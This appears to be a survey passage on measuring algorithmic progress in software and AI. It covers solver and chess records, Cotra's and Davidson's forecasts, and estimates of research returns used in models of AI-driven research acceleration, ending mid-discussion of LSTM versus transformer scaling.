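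In 2020, Hernandez and Brown, then at the AI company OpenAI, measured *A* for image recognition. They used the accuracy of their AlexNet as the fixed result. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, its five top-ranked labels included the correct one 79.1 percent of the time. They then trained newer networks, mostly from public code, and counted the computation each used to reach that accuracy. They calculated this by multiplying the operations per photo by the number of photos and the number of passes through the collection.

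| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in computation per pass | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet used more computation per pass than AlexNet but needed far fewer passes. In total, the required computation fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law, at one doubling every two years, gives a factor of 11 over the same period.

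The exact figure depends on some small decisions. AlexNet needed only 62 of its 90 passes to reach 78.8 percent, so using that accuracy as the target would have reduced the gain to a factor of 30. Hernandez and Brown also changed the *learning rate schedule*, which controls how strongly the network adjusts after each batch of photos, for every network except AlexNet. This often made the newer networks look two to four times as efficient. Without it, the gain might have been as low as 11, the same as the gain from Moore's law. The change is defensible because the original schedule was designed for final accuracy and a better schedule is itself an algorithmic improvement, but AlexNet did not get the same tuning.

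Counting operations also leaves out gains that the solver studies would have included. Using a graphics processor more fully, or calculating with less precise numbers, saves time without reducing the number of operations. In one public contest, the cost of training a network to a fixed accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. Better algorithms, cheaper cloud computing, newer chips and fuller use of them all contributed. So the factor of 44 covers fewer kinds of improvement than the "algorithmic gain" for CPLEX, which includes any engineering that saves time.

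#### From one task to the largest models

To get a figure for AI as a whole, Hernandez and Brown combined their result with an OpenAI estimate that computation in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold from 2012 to 2018. They used the gain of 25 that ShuffleNet had reached by then:

300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

In principle, matching the largest runs of 2018 with the methods of 2012 would have taken 7.5 million times as much computation as the largest runs of 2012. On a log scale, better algorithms supplied only 20 percent of this increase. Faster chips supplied 13 percent, since at a doubling every two years they improved 8-fold. The remaining 67 percent came from spending more money and running more processors at once. The physical part of effective compute is therefore quite different from the hardware gain in most solver studies. It is closer to the growth of computing in the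 factoring records, which also includes bigger budgets.

The multiplication also assumes that a gain measured on AlexNet, a small model by 2018 standards, holds for the largest models. In terms of the four running times at the start, this assumption sets the interaction to 1. It may be wrong, because in chess the gain from newer engines seems to be much larger on modern computers than on old ones.

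Hernandez and Brown call the product speculative and think that 25 is probably too low. They found faster gains elsewhere, such as a 61-fold saving in machine translation within three years. They also point out that their method counts only savings made after a program first achieves a result, so it omits any saving made by that first program. AlexNet, for example, may have needed far less computation than a scaled-up version of any earlier program. They suggest that such gains could add a factor of 100 or more, but they base this on a few examples and did not measure it.

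#### The comparison with older software

They cite Grace's findings for chess, Go, physics simulation, mixed integer programming (MIP) and SAT solving. They also charted the MIP data, which show speed doubling every 13 months for 21 years. They note that Bixby, the source of the data, had an incentive to show progress, and that they knew of no other related field with as much progress.

The classical data make the result less surprising but don't enter the calculation of 44 or of 7.5 million. Image recognition, solvers and chess all involve optimization problems that many people worked on, so Hernandez and Brown wondered whether such problems might follow an "algorithmic Moore's Law". If they did, rapid progress in AI would continue a trend several decades old and would be more likely to last.

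Their chart supports this less strongly than it appears to. They describe it as showing the total time spent on all problems, but it is based on Bixby's chained gains. Lodi's direct comparison of the CPLEX versions gives a doubling only every 32 months, which removes most of the apparent resemblance to the 16 months for image recognition.

### Cotra's halving time

The most influential use of these numbers was a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train *transformative AI*, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her report is known for estimating the required computation from *biological anchors*, such as the computing power of the human brain, the experience a person gathers while growing up, and the computation performed by evolution.

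These anchors give the requirement with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra then let three things change: computing became cheaper, developers spent more, and better algorithms lowered the requirement. The last part works like this, where *h* is the halving time in years:

requirement in year *t* = requirement in 2020 / 2^((*t* − 2020)/*h*)

She set the halving time *h* at about two to three years, depending on the anchor, and capped the total reduction from algorithmic progress. Over 20 years, a halving time of two years gives ten halvings, or a factor of about 1,000, while three years gives 6.7 halvings, or a factor of about 100.

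An invented example can show how much that tenfold difference moves the forecast. In it, transformative AI needs 100 million times as much effective compute as today's largest training run, and the physical computation in such runs grows tenfold every four years.

| Halving time | Gain from algorithms in 20 years | Years until the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithmic progress | 1 | 32 |
| 3 years | 100 | 23 |
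| 2 years | 1,000 | 20 |
| 16 months | 33,000 | 17 |
| 8 months | 1 billion | 11 |

Choosing two years instead of three brings the date forward by only three years, because physical computation is also growing. Leaving out algorithms delays it by nine years or more. A forecaster therefore needs some estimate of algorithmic progress, but for a threshold like this one, the exact choice within Cotra's range matters fairly little. It would matter more if physical computation grew more slowly.

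Cotra's main evidence was the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown had found for image recognition. Her evidence on classical software was secondhand and came from two sources. One was Hernandez and Brown's MIP chart, which showed a halving time of 13 months. The other was Grace's report, which Cotra chose not to examine in detail because it mostly predates deep learning and its results are hard to convert into computation for a fixed task. She relied instead on Paul Christiano, who later offered the chess prizes and who thought Grace's domains were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. The 13-month figure appears to come from the MIP record again, so the two sources are probably not independent.

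Cotra then chose a longer halving time than 16 months. Image recognition and MIP are narrow tasks with clear benchmarks, and large groups of researchers can work directly on improving the score. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so nobody could work directly on reducing the compute needed to train one. Progress would have to come indirectly, from improvements to other models, and perhaps from several areas at once. She acknowledged that the adjustment took a lot of judgment and expected that some readers would prefer a different one, possibly in the other direction.

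The classical studies can be converted into her unit by dividing the length of each period by the number of times speed doubled:

| Software and period | Algorithmic gain | Halving time, months |
|---|---|---|
| MIP, 1991–2007, chained | 29,000 | 13 |
| LP, 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 16 |
| Chess, 2013–2021 | 32 | 19 |
| MIP, 1991–2007, direct | 67.9 | 32 |
| Chess, 1994–2021 | 800 | 34 |
| MIP, 2001–2020 | 50 | 43 |
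| SAT, 2007–2009 | 15% a year | 60 |
| LP, 2001–2020 | 9 | 76 |

Cotra's 24 to 36 months falls near the middle of this list. Several of these results appeared only after 2020, so they are a modest independent check on her range as a summary of classical software. The results also depend heavily on the period measured. Extrapolating LP's 16 months forward from 2004 would have predicted about a 3,300-fold gain over the next sixteen years, whereas Koch and colleagues measured a 9-fold gain over the slightly longer period from 2001 to 2020.

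Yudkowsky returned to his old objection in 2021. He argued that transformative AI would probably use algorithms quite unlike those of 2020, so the computation it would need with 2020 algorithms is the wrong quantity to estimate, and a smooth halving time can't correct it. Cotra had spread her probabilities over many orders of magnitude and allowed for some chance that 2020 methods would need more computation than any of her anchors implied. Her approach is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty about how much computation is needed, but it handles less well the possibility that one discovery suddenly reduces that amount, as clause learning did for some SAT problems. The classical record doesn't rule out such a drop, although drops of that size are rare in it.

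### From calendar time to research effort

A fixed halving time also assumes the same pace whoever does the research, which is the flaw Yudkowsky saw in Kurzweil's chart. Even before AI contributed to research, the pace had depended on growing investment. Hernandez and Brown cite a rise in private investment in AI startups from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and they think this growth was probably important in sustaining the gains they measured. If investment had stopped growing, the 16-month halving time might have lengthened.

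Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, changed this in a 2023 model of takeoff. He asked how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. Like Cotra, he set a threshold in effective compute, the number of operations required with 2022 algorithms. But in his model, algorithmic efficiency grows with the amount of research, and AI systems do more of that research as they improve. The halving time is therefore an output of the model and can shorten as takeoff proceeds.

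This is close to the function of computing power and engineering time that Yudkowsky had asked for in 2013. It requires an estimate of the returns to research effort, meaning how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles, which neither Grace nor Cotra had estimated. Davidson took his evidence on software chiefly from machine learning, especially image recognition, and the solver results no longer directly helped set the rate. He kept mainly the form of the calculation from the older discussion, a hardware factor multiplied by a software factor.

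By then, direct measurements had begun to replace the analogies. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), from the research institute Epoch AI, put the halving time for image recognition at about nine months, much shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16. Two years later, *Algorithmic progress in language models* put it at about eight months for language models (plausible range 5 to 14). An eight-month halving time means nearly a threefold gain per year, compared with 1.3- to 1.4-fold in Cotra's model. Both studies fitted statistical curves to published results, as Hernandez and Brown had suggested for cases where scaling up an old model would be too expensive.

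The language model study still cites the solver literature for comparison, but its eight-month estimate doesn't depend on it. Epoch AI's GATE, a 2025 model of how automation might affect the economy, again multiplies computing hardware by software efficiency and lets research raise both. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, attributed about half of current AI progress to algorithms. The resemblance to Grace's "half" for chess and Go is superficial, because the group was describing progress in modern AI. The group's later model, which it has continued to revise in 2026, also combines training computation with software efficiency that depends on research effort.

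Some recent work assumes no hardware growth. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an AI that improves faster and faster on a fixed amount of hardware, so in the formula for effective compute, *C* is constant and all growth comes from *A*. This adds a mathematical model to Sotala's earlier argument. Classical software has become relevant again because SAT solvers and chess engines are among the few programs with long enough records for estimating returns to research.

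The change from fixed halving times to research effort gave these models a more plausible mechanism but made them depend on quantities that are harder to observe. A halving time requires two measurements of the same task in different years. A returns estimate also requires a measure of research effort, which Grace had already struggled to find in 2013. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill ask how much AI progress would speed up if a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers, all worked on it. They write that existing answers rest on data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize", and recommend experiments as the best way to improve the evidence.

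## Estimates of returns to research effort and their use in takeoff models

If AI systems take over AI research, the amount of research could grow much faster than it ever has. A takeoff model therefore needs an estimate of how much algorithms improve with more research, as well as how fast they have improved so far. Chess is one of the few fields with usable records of both, though Christiano concedes in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* that it is "not the most relevant domain to future AI".

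### The equation for idea production

Most of this work uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to model economic growth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

growth rate of *A* = θ × *A*^(−β) × *I*^λ

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *I* is the research input (the number of researchers at work, for example) and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well people can do research in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if λ is 0.5, they make it only 41 percent faster. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve. The returns to research effort are the ratio of the two:

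*r* = λ / β

Suppose efficiency rose 16-fold while research input rose 4-fold, both at steady rates. Efficiency doubled four times and research input doubled twice, so *r* is 4 / 2 = 2. For example, λ = 1 and β = 0.5 give this result. With these values, the 16-fold gain makes further progress 16^0.5 = 4 times harder, and the 4-fold rise in research input exactly offsets this.

When yearly research grows at a steady rate for a long time, cumulative research doubles as often as yearly research does. So *r* is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research.

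### Why the threshold is 1

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so *I* grows in proportion to *A*. The equation becomes:

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, which means that *r* is above 1, every improvement makes the next one come sooner. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates both cases with imaginary AIs that each write one research paper a month:

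| | First doubling of efficiency | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs at work | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Slowing case: papers needed | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Slowing case: months | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Accelerating case: papers needed | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Accelerating case: months | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the slowing case, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, but the number of AIs only doubles, so *r* is log 2 / log 3, or 0.63. In the accelerating case, each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, and *r* is 1.7. The time per doubling shrinks so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. That can't happen, so physical limits would eventually push *r* down.

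Progress can be rapid for a while even if *r* is below 1. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a month and *r* is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in a little under a year.

### Epoch AI's estimates

Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* for five kinds of software, using the best data they could find on each:

| Field | Measure of efficiency | Measure of research | Estimate of *r* | Uncertainty |
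|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, from 2013 | Computation saved, converted from Elo | Test runs per day | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Doubling every 2 years (assumed) | Authors of papers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 9-fold gain | Authors of papers | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Image recognition, 2012–2022 | Training computation, halving every 9 months | Authors of papers | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
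| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Training experience needed, halving every 11 months | Authors of papers | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |

The ranges in the last four rows should contain the true value with 90 percent probability, if the equation and the data are right. Reinforcement learning means training a program by trial and error.

**Stockfish** has by far the best data, with efficiency measured on about 255 dates and research measured daily. Erdil and colleagues measured research by counting the tests completed on Fishtest, a network of computers that plays test games to find out whether developers' changes help. Their estimate of 0.83 is a little over one standard error below 1, so the true value could easily be above 1.

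A cruder method would have divided the growth rate of efficiency (55 percent a year) by the growth rate of tests (23 percent a year), giving an *r* of 2.4, well above 1. This overstates *r* because a program keeps improving even when research stays constant. If the number of tests were constant, its growth rate would be zero, and dividing by it would make *r* infinite.

The conversion from Elo may also make 0.83 too high. It treats every 99 points as a doubling of efficiency, so the 631 points between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 in the developers' tests become a roughly 80-fold gain. Hippke's direct comparison of the two versions found a gain of about 32-fold. If the conversion overstates the number of doublings by the same proportion throughout, *r* is about 0.65. Part of the efficiency gain also came from the switch to a neural network in 2020, and the count of tests excludes the computation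 used to train it.

The tests do seem to matter. Erdil and colleagues rejected a model in which research has no effect (λ = 0) as an equally good explanation of the record, with a *p*-value of 0.004, but they could not rule out that people run more tests when the engine looks promising. The same check on productivity in the whole US economy gave a *p*-value of 0.13, so even decades of yearly data did not clearly link progress to the number of researchers.

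For each of the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They started from a broad prior for *r*, with a median of 1 and a 90 percent range from 0.03 to 37, and updated it on that rate. This narrows the range a lot, but a single average rate isn't enough to test whether the equation describes the field at all.

The SAT estimate is the only one whose whole range lies above 1, and it has the weakest source. Erdil and colleagues assumed that solvers doubled in speed every two years, like Moore's law, because the time-leap test had found algorithms at least as important as hardware, but the test did not measure such a speedup. If solvers instead sped up by 15 percent a year, the rate from the 2007 and 2009 SAT competitions, simply dividing the growth rates gives an *r* of about 1.7 instead of 4.2.

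For linear programming, the choice of years matters even more. Erdil and colleagues' figures imply that the number of authors grew by about 7 percent a year. If it grew at that rate throughout, Bixby's 3,300-fold gain between 1988 and 2004 would give an *r* of about 7, while the stall in the following decade would give roughly zero. The estimate of 1.1 comes from a period that covers part of the boom and all of the stall, and *r* may not be stable in a field that advances in jumps.

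Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* presents these results for a general audience. It calls an *r* above 1 "very plausible" but does not consider the data strong evidence that software progress could keep accelerating on its own. It gives the Stockfish estimate the most weight because of the data behind it, and says that none of the results above 1 is statistically significant. The SAT range is strictly an exception, but treating it as not significant is sensible because it relies on an assumed growth rate.

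The self-sustaining loop depends on how many AI researchers a computer can run, but the image recognition data measure how much computation it takes to train a program, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience the program needs. So even a precise estimate of 1.4 for *r* in training would not show that this loop exceeds the threshold.

### What counts as research

Tests, code changes and authors are all reasonable measures of the work that goes into a chess engine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engine becomes 16 times as efficient while its daily tests rise 32-fold, its code changes 8-fold and its active authors 4-fold. Dividing the four doublings in efficiency by the number of doublings in each measure gives an *r* of 0.8 with tests, 1.3 with code changes and 2 with authors. The same history therefore implies that progress will slow down if work is measured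 by tests, but speed up if it is measured by code changes or authors.

The choice of which researchers to count has the same effect. For a chess engine, Erdil and colleagues could defend counting only the people who work on the leading engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows faster because it starts from almost nothing, so it gives a lower *r*. For image recognition, they counted only authors who used deep learning, a group that by their figures roughly doubled every 13 months. Counting all computer vision researchers would probably have given slower growth and a higher *r*.

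Counting researchers also assumes that their average productivity stays constant. If a boom attracts less experienced people, real research input grows more slowly than the count, and the true *r* is higher than the estimate. Ideas borrowed from other fields make the estimate too high, because they improve the software without appearing in the count. Choosing the measure that best fits the record of progress may not solve this, because Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure of research fits noticeably better than assuming that research has no effect.

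### How takeoff models use the estimates

Davidson's 2023 model came out before these estimates. According to Erdil and colleagues, he calculated *r* by dividing growth rates, a method that overestimates it threefold for Stockfish. For image recognition, the field he relied on most, the method gives almost the same result (1.45 instead of 1.44). His model also includes better chips, higher spending and a period in which AI does only part of the research, so it can produce a fast takeoff even if software progress alone would slow down. He found a higher *r* for hardware than for software, about 7 over hardware's history and about 5 for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022.

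In their 2025 analysis for Forethought, Eth and Davidson rely mainly on Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, the field most like modern AI. They list the results for chess, SAT solving and linear programming but consider them less relevant to advanced AI. Epoch AI gives the most weight to the field with the best data, where its estimate is below 1.

Forethought also gets an *r* of about 4 for algorithms in general by dividing the median improvement in Sherry and Thompson's textbook survey, 28 percent a year, by the growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7 percent a year. But 28 percent is the median for problems of size one billion. For size one million the median is 15 percent, which gives an *r* of about 2, and for size one thousand it is 6 percent, which gives about 0.9. Also, few of the people in those jobs were designing better algorithms for textbook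 problems.

Eth and Davidson then adjust for gains missing from the data. Better ways of using a trained model add to the gains from training it, which might raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and new abilities that don't show up as efficiency might double it again. Their best guess is therefore 1 to 4, or about 0.5 to 2 with hardware held fixed. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last if *r* is 0.5, and 71 percent as long if *r* is 2. They call a self-sustaining acceleration "at least decently likely", but the adjustments behind that judgment are larger than the gap between 1.4 and 1.

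Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assigns probability distributions to the main quantities and runs the model many times with values drawn from them. It, too, draws heavily on Epoch AI's estimates. It assumes that efficiency could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits, equal to 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress. One reader objected that several inputs were little more than guesses, and worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. Repeated runs show how much the results can vary given the chosen inputs, but they don't make those inputs more reliable.

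The supplement to *AI 2027* relies less on *r* and more on estimates of how long human researchers would need to develop superhuman AI without help from AI. This avoids choosing a measure of past research effort but requires guessing directly how long work that nobody has done would take.

### Experiments need computing power

The main objection to all these models is that AI progress depends on experiments as well as researchers' thinking, and the available computing power limits how many experiments they can run. Computing power grew quickly throughout the periods that Epoch AI studied, so some of the progress credited to additional researchers may have come from additional computing power.

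Suppose research input depends on both:

*I* = (researchers)^(1/3) × (computing for experiments)^(2/3)

If AI supplies 1,000 times as many researchers with the same computers, research input rises only 10-fold. If researchers and computing grew at the same rate in the past, the returns to adding researchers alone would be a third of the measured *r*. The estimate for image recognition would drop from 1.4 to about 0.5, and of the four estimates based on authors, only the doubtful one for SAT solving would stay above 1. The exponent of two thirds comes from an automatically generated summary of an article by Ho and Whitfill, so it is better treated as an example than as a measurement. The limit could also be stricter if every useful experiment needed a fixed amount of computing, because beyond some point more researchers would add nothing.

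The Stockfish estimate already has this problem because it measures research by the number of tests, and each test uses computer time. A million AI programmers could propose more changes to Stockfish, but they would still have to wait for Fishtest to test them.

Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs. If training a given model takes half the computation, researchers can run twice as many experiments of that size on the same machines. In the formula above, both factors would then grow with efficiency, and *r* would return to its full value. For image recognition, *r* would exceed 1 as long as the computation needed per experiment halved slightly more than five times for every ten doublings of efficiency.

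This is a strong reply if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4, its leading 2023 model, from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. AI researchers might also choose their experiments better, catch mistakes before running them and stop them as soon as the result is clear. The reply is much weaker if ideas have to be tested on the largest models. Developers tend to use efficiency gains to make those models bigger, so the experiments would need as much computation as before. Epoch AI thinks software progress may do little to reduce the computation needed for experiments.

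Fixed hardware might also make ideas run out sooner, because researchers could no longer pick the easiest improvements at each new scale of computing. In chess, Hippke's tests show little sign of this during roughly the period of the Stockfish estimate, but suggest a large effect since the mid-1990s.

Training time is another constraint, because training a leading model can take months regardless of how many AI researchers are available. Eth and Davidson respond that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could make training three times as fast and still leave a tenfold gain for a larger model. They expect training time to delay an acceleration rather than prevent it.

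Research may also be hard to divide among many workers, which the equation represents with a low λ. In a July 2026 report cited by *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that this difficulty could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research. Erdil and colleagues estimate λ at 0.39 for Stockfish, so doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by only 31 percent. A low λ makes progress less explosive if *r* is above 1 and makes the slowdown gentler if *r* is below 1. With their values for Stockfish and all research automated, each doubling would take only 6 percent longer than the last, compared with 16 percent if λ were 1 and *r* the same.

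### Measuring the loop in current AI research

In September 2026, Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors examined the whole loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Their model traces how a 1 percent improvement in algorithms affects the abilities of AI systems, and how those abilities affect the discovery of further improvements. It multiplies the strengths of these links and adds the direct effect of existing algorithms on new discoveries. If the total exceeds 1, algorithms that are 1 percent better improve more than 1 percent faster, and progress sustains its own acceleration. When research input rises in proportion to efficiency, this is the same condition as *r* > 1. A shortage of computing or data weakens one of the links, so an acceleration can start and later die out.

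By this standard, the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good predicted might not follow from automating research if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

They then estimate how close current AI comes to the threshold, without relying on solvers or chess engines. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. In their model, the acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the gain since the launch of coding agents has been about 9 percent per point. If these effects compound, a ten-point increase would make research 2.4 times as productive, compared with about 4 times at the threshold.

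They call this a rough calculation and see evidence that the effect is growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The 9 percent figure may be unreliable, because engineers can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them, and faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same amount if research is limited by experiments.

AI companies have better data. Cunningham and his co-authors ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI models. The spending figures would be especially useful because Epoch AI's author counts don't include how much computing those authors used.

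## Is progress on fixed problems a sound guide to machine learning?

Forecasters used records of progress in solvers and chess engines because machine learning had hardly any of its own. It now has several, so one can check whether the older fields were a good *reference class*, the set of past cases used to forecast a new one.

The case for using fixed problems was reasonable. Chess and linear programming have records going back more than thirty years, and anyone with a suitable machine can time an old and a new solver on the same problem. Much of the progress came from communities of programmers who improved working code step by step, and a good deal of AI research looks similar. When one critic of Christiano's chess prizes objected that chess programs had advanced through small tricks instead of deep insights, Christiano replied that machine learning had too.

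The first measurements in machine learning also fitted the older pattern. Hernandez and Brown found that better algorithms had reduced the computation needed for image recognition 44-fold, compared with an 11-fold gain from Moore's law. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* rated algorithms "roughly as important" as additional computation.

The critic of the chess prizes also pointed out that software produced nearly all the progress in some fields and hardware nearly all of it in others. Chess was chosen because it is easy to measure, which gives no reason to think that progress in AI splits between hardware and software in the same way. Christiano answered that people who study many fields will usually guess better about a new one than people who reject every comparison. That is a good reason to look at several fields, but it doesn't justify applying any one field's rate of progress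 to AI.

### Where the comparison is weak

A MIP solver stops when it has proved that no better answer exists, so its running time measures how long it takes to solve the problem. Training a language model has no such end point, so researchers pick a test score and count the computation needed to train a model that reaches it. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* warns that the choice of score can decide the result. An old method can reach an easy score with some extra computation, which makes newer methods look only slightly better. If the score is so hard that the old method may not reach it at any practical scale, algorithms appear to explain almost all of the progress. Comparisons of MIP solvers have the same difficulty with problems that old solvers never finished, although people agree on what it means to solve one.

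Measuring training computation also leaves out the computation needed to use a model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved as much as they would have with ten times more training. These models also need much more computation to run. The closest classical case is a chess engine with a neural evaluation, which also does part of its computing in advance.

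A linear program from 1990 is still the same problem today, but AI tests stop being useful within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that the first two GPT models would both score zero on the hard mathematics test FrontierMath, although the second was much better. Two of OpenAI's later models would both score almost perfectly on the older test WinoGrande. A long record therefore has to join many short ones, as Bixby did with successive versions of CPLEX, and it is open to the same doubts. A tenfold saving in labelling photos and a later tenfold saving in writing code do not multiply into a hundredfold saving in either task.

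Linear programming has no equivalent of training data. A language model can improve because somebody filtered its training text more carefully, even if the training program is unchanged. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* therefore prefers the term "software progress" to "algorithmic progress". The distinction matters for forecasts because others can copy an idea almost for free, while good data may be expensive or run out.

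By Erdil and colleagues' counts, the number of authors also grew far faster in deep learning for image recognition than in LP. A rate of progress measured in a slowly growing field may be too low for a field whose budgets are growing rapidly, and a rate measured during that rapid growth may be too high once budgets level off.

A reader raised a related objection with Cotra in an online discussion, saying that SAT solving, factoring, scheduling and linear optimization seemed only weakly analogous to the search for general AI. The reader argued that in the older fields, hundreds of researchers studied specific problems in depth and found slightly better solutions, while AI advanced when creative pioneers found a new way to frame a problem and a fairly simple design to match. The reader would have preferred data on younger fields, or on how often breakthroughs surprise the people working in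 a field.

Cotra replied by citing Sherry and Thompson's work, which covers many more fields. This eases the worry that a few showcase domains are unusual, but it doesn't answer the main objection, because nearly all the textbook families are also fixed problems with exact answers. Still, the reader's contrast is too sharp, because clause learning and barrier methods were new ways to frame a problem, and small improvements are common in AI.

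Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* starts from the rate of progress in image recognition, about a 2.5-fold gain per year, and applies a "domain transfer multiplier" because progress toward transformative AI may be faster or slower. If forecasters need this correction between two kinds of machine learning, they need a larger and less certain one to extrapolate from linear programming.

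### Estimates from published models

Most direct estimates rely on models that other people have trained. For each model, researchers need the release date, a measure of ability and the amount of computation used to train it, which companies often keep secret.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* estimates a nine-month halving time for image recognition, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the vision study attributed 25 to 70 percent of the improvement to algorithms, 30 to 55 percent to computation and 10 to 30 percent to more data.

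The language model study starts from a *scaling law*, a formula for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text (its *loss*):

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, *D* is the amount of training text, and *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The other letters are constants. To represent better algorithms, the study supposes that each parameter and each piece of text becomes more useful by a fixed percentage every year, and it estimates those percentages from about 230 models. Training takes roughly 6*ND* operations, so the two gains multiply. If the usefulness of parameters doubled every 24 months and that of text every 12 (invented numbers), the required computation would halve every 8 months:

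1 / (1/24 + 1/12) = 8

The preferred version gives a doubling time of 8.4 months for algorithmic gains, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold algorithmic gain. Physical computation grew about a million-fold over the same period, so algorithms account for 42 percent of the combined gain on a log scale. A separate calculation uses Shapley values to divide up the improvement in predictions, and it attributes only 5 to 40 percent of that improvement to algorithms.

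Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold saving on any one task, just as nobody observed Bixby's average gain of 29,000-fold. The formula also assumes that every laboratory's methods are equally good in a given year. According to Gundlach and colleagues, better methods tend to go with bigger budgets, and correcting for this might reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

#### Joining many tests

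Ho and colleagues avoided relying on one kind of text by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula resembles Elo, with a test in place of the opponent:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a* × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. If *a* is 2, a model one unit above that difficulty should score 88 percent. Since many models took several tests, the fit can place all of them on one scale.

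Capability points, like Elo points, still have to be converted into computation. In three generations of Meta's Llama models, capability rose on average by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of training computation. Leading models gained a further 0.297 units a year that computation did not explain. The yearly gain in efficiency is therefore

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The conversion rate is the weak point. Using only the second Llama generation gives a yearly gain of a factor of 4, while using only Llama 3.1 gives a factor of 20, and Ho and colleagues don't know why they differ. Their full range runs from 1, which means no progress, to 50.

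#### The cheapest model at each level

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates *catch-up progress*, the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a level of ability that has already been achieved. For each level on a public index of AI ability, it fits a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new record for low training computation. The median line implies a 16-fold gain per year, and an average weighted toward the levels the post treats as more informative implies about 60-fold. Taking other research into account, the post forecasts about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

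Trend lines fitted to only a few models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. Epoch AI points out that a fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year.

Epoch AI's newsletter author, who worked on several of these estimates, guesses that training efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times, and admits that the guess might change from day to day. At that rate, training should have become roughly a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Yet the two models' designs are not very different, which raises doubts about what the estimate means.

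### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues took a more direct approach by training old and new kinds of model themselves. They compared an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, with a *transformer*. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running memory, while a transformer can relate all parts of a passage to each other directly.

For both types, the loss above an unavoidable 1.9 fell as a power of the training computation *C*:

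LSTM: excess loss = 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)

Transformer: excess loss = 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093)

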